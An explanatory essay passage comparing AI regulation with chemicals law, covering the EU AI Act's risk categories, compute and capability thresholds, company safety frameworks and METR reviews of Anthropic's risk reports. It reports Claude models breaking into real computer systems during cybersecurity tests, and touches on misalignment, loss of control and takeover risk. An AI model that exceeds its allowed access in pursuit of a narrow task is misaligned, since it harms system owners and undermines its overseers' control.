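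A further objection is that the Act doesn't weigh benefits against risks. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh a remaining risk. Suppose an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors, but nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the provider justify that lack of transparency by pointing to the better diagnoses.

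Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, make a more technical criticism. Writing about the 2023 draft, they argue that the Act treats the sources of risk as fixed and separate, when the danger often comes from how they interact. They borrow a framework from research on climate change, in which risk depends on four things:

- *Hazard*, such as biased data or a model that nobody can interpret.
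- *Exposure*, meaning the people, property and rights within reach of the hazard. This is broader than exposure in toxicology.
- *Vulnerability*, meaning whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as poverty, illness or a lack of oversight.
- *Response*, meaning protections that already exist, such as data protection law.

Biased data in the CV tool might do little damage if applicants can easily appeal and have many other employers to try, but it could be disastrous in a town with one large employer and no appeals. Novelli and colleagues want assessors to build realistic scenarios like these, so that one system could be high-risk in one scenario and minimal-risk in another. Assessors would then test whether the restrictions were proportionate to the rights and interests at stake.

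This method would describe risk better than Annex III does, but it would make the law harder to apply. A provider selling to thousands of employers can't know each one's local job market, and it might not learn which rules applied until it had finished a long analysis. It would also have an incentive to choose reassuring scenarios. The method seems better suited to Article 9, which already requires the provider to study its system's risks, and Novelli and colleagues also propose it for internal risk management.

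Gasiola and colleagues argue that the categories are based on risk. In their view, lawmakers assessed the risks in the abstract when they wrote the lists, starting with the uses that could do grave harm. Likelihood comes second, and at that stage Article 6(3) exempts listed systems whose risk turns out to be low.

Considering severity first can give a different answer from the usual formula of probability times severity. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of doing 1 unit. The expected harm is 0.1 units for the first and 0.5 for the second. A regulator using the formula would worry more about the second system, while one who started with severity would concentrate on the first and might never estimate the probability of harm from the second. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the formula alone can't explain Article 5, which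 bans some practices however unlikely the harm.

They also answer the objection that nobody can put a number on a fundamental right. Courts sometimes do, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. Where a monetary value makes no sense, as with freedom of expression, assessors can still rank violations by severity.

On benefits, Gasiola and colleagues point to the exceptions in Article 5. Lawmakers allowed emotion recognition at work for medical reasons because they thought the purpose justified it. So they weighed some benefits when they wrote the rules, but that doesn't help a provider whose system is unusually beneficial. The severity-first reading doesn't make up for the lack of evidence, because lawmakers still needed some basis for deciding which harms were severe.

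The strongest point in their reply is that if providers choose how to measure risk, they can choose the method that gives the lowest number. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The CV tool's provider could report the 0.5% chance per applicant and leave out the 5,000 expected victims. It could also test the tool on very few people. If the true error rate is 1 in 200, a test on 20 applicants has a 90% chance of finding no wrongful rejections, and the provider might then report a risk of zero. A more cautious analyst would calculate the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result, which is about 14%.

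Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring risk estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would help with Article 9, which already requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate risk. It would also help regulators spot when a provider has chosen a method because it suits them.

### How close is this to a chemical ban?

The comparison in this part is an inference from the wording of the laws and doesn't come from Novelli and colleagues or Gasiola and colleagues.

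Annex III is not a purely hazard-based rule. A purely hazard-based rule would restrict all software that can rank people, however it was used. Annex III restricts such software when employers use it on job applicants, but not when a magazine uses it to rank tennis players. The listed use includes some information about exposure, because it specifies who is affected and what they could lose, but it doesn't specify how many people are affected or how often.

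Annex III is closer to the generic risk approach, as in a ban on carcinogens in all toys. A provider can't get its tool off the list by showing that it reaches very few people. Several of the bans in Article 5 work the same way, including the one on emotion recognition at work.

There are important differences from the cosmetics ban, though:

| | Carcinogen in a cosmetic | AI tool that screens CVs |
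|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | The substance's classification | The use listed in Annex III |
| What follows | A ban | Requirements, including risk management |
| Who decides on an exception | The Commission, with scientific advice | The provider, subject to later checks |

The high-risk label brings requirements instead of a ban, so putting a harmless tool in the category does less damage than banning it would. The bakery can still use its CV tool, although a small provider may stop selling the tool if the paperwork is too expensive.

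The exception is a bigger concern, because it gives the decision to the company with the most to gain from a low estimate of the risk. An AI provider can decide for itself that Article 6(3) applies, register the system and start selling it, and the authorities may never ask to see its reasoning. The cosmetics procedure is much slower, but the company has to convince the Commission and its scientific advisers that an ingredient is safe. The profiling rule limits the problem, because an inspector does not have to trust the provider's figures to check whether a tool evaluates people.

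## Are rules based on an AI model's capabilities hazard-based?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't suit general-purpose models, because the same model can write poems, screen CVs or look for security holes in a power company's software. Lawmakers and AI companies base their rules for the most advanced models largely on what the models can do. This is close to regulating a chemical by its hazard, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a potential source of harm even if nobody asks it to. But reaching a capability threshold usually leads to extra safeguards rather than a ban like the one on carcinogens in face cream.

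### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Rules for advanced models can start from any of three measurements.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under extra rules. Companies can measure this computation cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take 1,000 chips about a year. Computation isn't itself dangerous, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable and so can do more damage. The nearest equivalent in chemicals law is REACH, which requires more safety data as a company's annual tonnage of a substance rises, although tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, while compute is a rough guide to hazard.

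A *capability threshold* is a level of ability beyond which a model needs extra safety measures. Testers give the model tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, and see how well it does. A capability threshold is the closest of the three to a hazard criterion.

A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on how probable and how severe a harm may be, but the name can be misleading. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used "risk thresholds" for limits it defined by capability.

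### What the laws require

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, without anyone estimating the probability of harm. A provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, partly based on its number of users, so the rules take some account of exposure.

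Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, they must define tiers by the model's capabilities, and may refine them using its tendencies or estimates of risk. They must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The code therefore resembles the EU's approach to most pesticides, in which regulators consider hazard first and then assess risk.

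California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no numerical threshold for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Companies choose the capability thresholds themselves, and the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

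Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, and it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute. They might raise it because cheaper chips let smaller companies exceed it, or because they learn that models just above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler also wanted to exclude fine-tuning and other later training, which usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote. The EU and California both count it, which now seems the better choice because companies have since begun to use far more compute for later training.

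### How companies set capability thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

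This definition doesn't require counting how many novices want a weapon, but it assumes a type of user and a type of misuse, so it is less purely hazard-based than a cancer classification. It is closer to the generic risk approach, as in a ban on carcinogens in toys.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can revise its own thresholds, whereas a chemical company can't rewrite the criteria for a carcinogen when its product gets close to them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The consequences have changed too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the policy's third version abandons a commitment to slow down or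 stop unilaterally if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Why not set a limit on risk itself?

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

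Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm that society cares about. Risk thresholds also make different risks comparable, so a company that measures every risk in expected deaths is less likely to be unintentionally strict about biology and lax about hacking. And a limit set in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable.

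The risk from an AI model is hard to estimate. AI has caused few large accidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why models fail. The information needed for an estimate is also split between AI companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A strict limit on risk would also reward companies for producing low estimates, a problem that Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. Even where the data are better, regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

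They therefore recommend using the risk threshold and the capability threshold together. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit. The company relies mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works:

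added risk ≈ people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each person's chance of success

The last factor reflects the hazard, and the other two describe exposure. Suppose society accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major biological attack. The table gives the largest increase in each person's chance of success that keeps the added risk within that limit.

| People who try each year | No safeguards | Safeguards stop 99% of them |
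|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 20 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Testing the model can help estimate the last factor, but not how many people will try. If that number could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the right capability threshold is uncertain by a factor of 100. A capability threshold makes the daily decision easier, but setting it still requires a guess about exposure.

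For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Strong safeguards, including compulsory screening of DNA orders, lowered the second estimate to about 0.4%. The experts typically expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already done so. These estimates are some evidence that safeguards matter a great deal, but they are opinions about an event with almost no track record and so a poor basis for enforcing a limit of 1 in 10,000.

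The uncertainty is worse for the risk that people lose control of AI systems altogether. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic rates this kind of risk in words, such as "low" and "very low".

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

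In chemical terms, the hazard is much the same but the exposure differs, as with bleach in a locked cupboard. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June, it limited exposure by sending queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the queries were harmless.

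A capability threshold that applies to the underlying model covers both products, Fable and Mythos. A risk assessment has to treat them separately, and it isn't obvious which would pose more risk. Fable has far more users, but most of them can't easily reach the dangerous abilities. Mythos has fewer users with more access, so its risk depends on how well Anthropic checks the applicants.

Exposure can also change without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors. A risk estimate that assumed the filters were running would have been wrong for eleven months. The models' capabilities were the same with or without the filters, which is a good reason to let capability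 trigger the rules. A thief who stole the model would also escape any safeguard that runs outside it.

### When low risk depends on low capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in two parts. The October part covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, though only as a best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could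 have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

The argument is sound as long as its premise holds. In the formula above, if a model adds almost nothing to anyone's chance of success, the risk stays low even if the safeguards are useless. But if capability grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the risk also grows tenfold. Keeping the risk low then depends on the safeguards, and a company that has relied on limited capability may only then find out whether they are good enough.

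Limited capability is also getting harder to demonstrate. A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had done so well on most autonomy tests by the time of its February 2026 report that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

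By November METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again accepted that catastrophic risk was low for the mid-July models, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, though it only helps if the company notices that a model has crossed it.

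### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A model's measured capability depends on how well testers draw it out, so a low score may reflect a weak test. Better instructions, more time or extra software can make the same model do much better. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training computation would.

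Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos 5.2 shows how much room this leaves for judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, a problem that better software might fix. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have crossed it. Toxicologists also disagree about glyphosate's tumours, but they have published criteria to argue over.

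AI models also have tendencies, which have no real equivalent in chemicals. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration gave them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with the same hacking skills but different tendencies might have stopped. The incidents fit the aviation engineers' idea of a hazard better than the toxicologists', because the danger lay in the state of the whole system. A rule based only on capabilities would therefore miss part of the danger.

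Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then copy the model and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. By contrast, a regulator can order a shampoo off the shelves and expect the remaining bottles to run out. An assessor can't count on a developer to control exposure after publishing the weights, so a capability threshold makes more sense for these models than for models that stay on the company's own computers.

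### Too strict or too late?

The main objection to capability thresholds, also made to hazard-based rules on chemicals, is that they neglect the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglected how probable that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model and society may improve its defences. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable, and that for now this protects people from an AI takeover.

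Capability thresholds can also ignore benefits. A hospital can use the same skill a criminal would use to find a flaw in its software, and find it first. Restricting access partly solves this problem. Access to Mythos works a little like a derogation for a banned cosmetic ingredient, because an applicant with a specific need can get what the public can't. Koessler and colleagues would also let large benefits justify a less strict threshold.

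Supporters of early action reply that evidence of risk may come too late, since the first solid data on a rare catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Cotra considers it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. This argument is strongest where the harm would be enormous or irreversible, as with weapons or published model weights. It is much weaker for harms like AI-written fraud, where small cases appear early and regulators can learn from them.

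The law also has to specify who must prove what. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Calvin objected to this "enormously high bar", according to Mowshowitz's summary, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

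EU pesticide law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under the draft bill, however, a model could stay in use while officials tried to prove that a disaster was likely and imminent. Because there is no settled way to measure some of these risks, officials could fail to prove this even if the danger were real. If the law let them act on a capability threshold instead, they could present test results in court, and the company could still challenge the tests.
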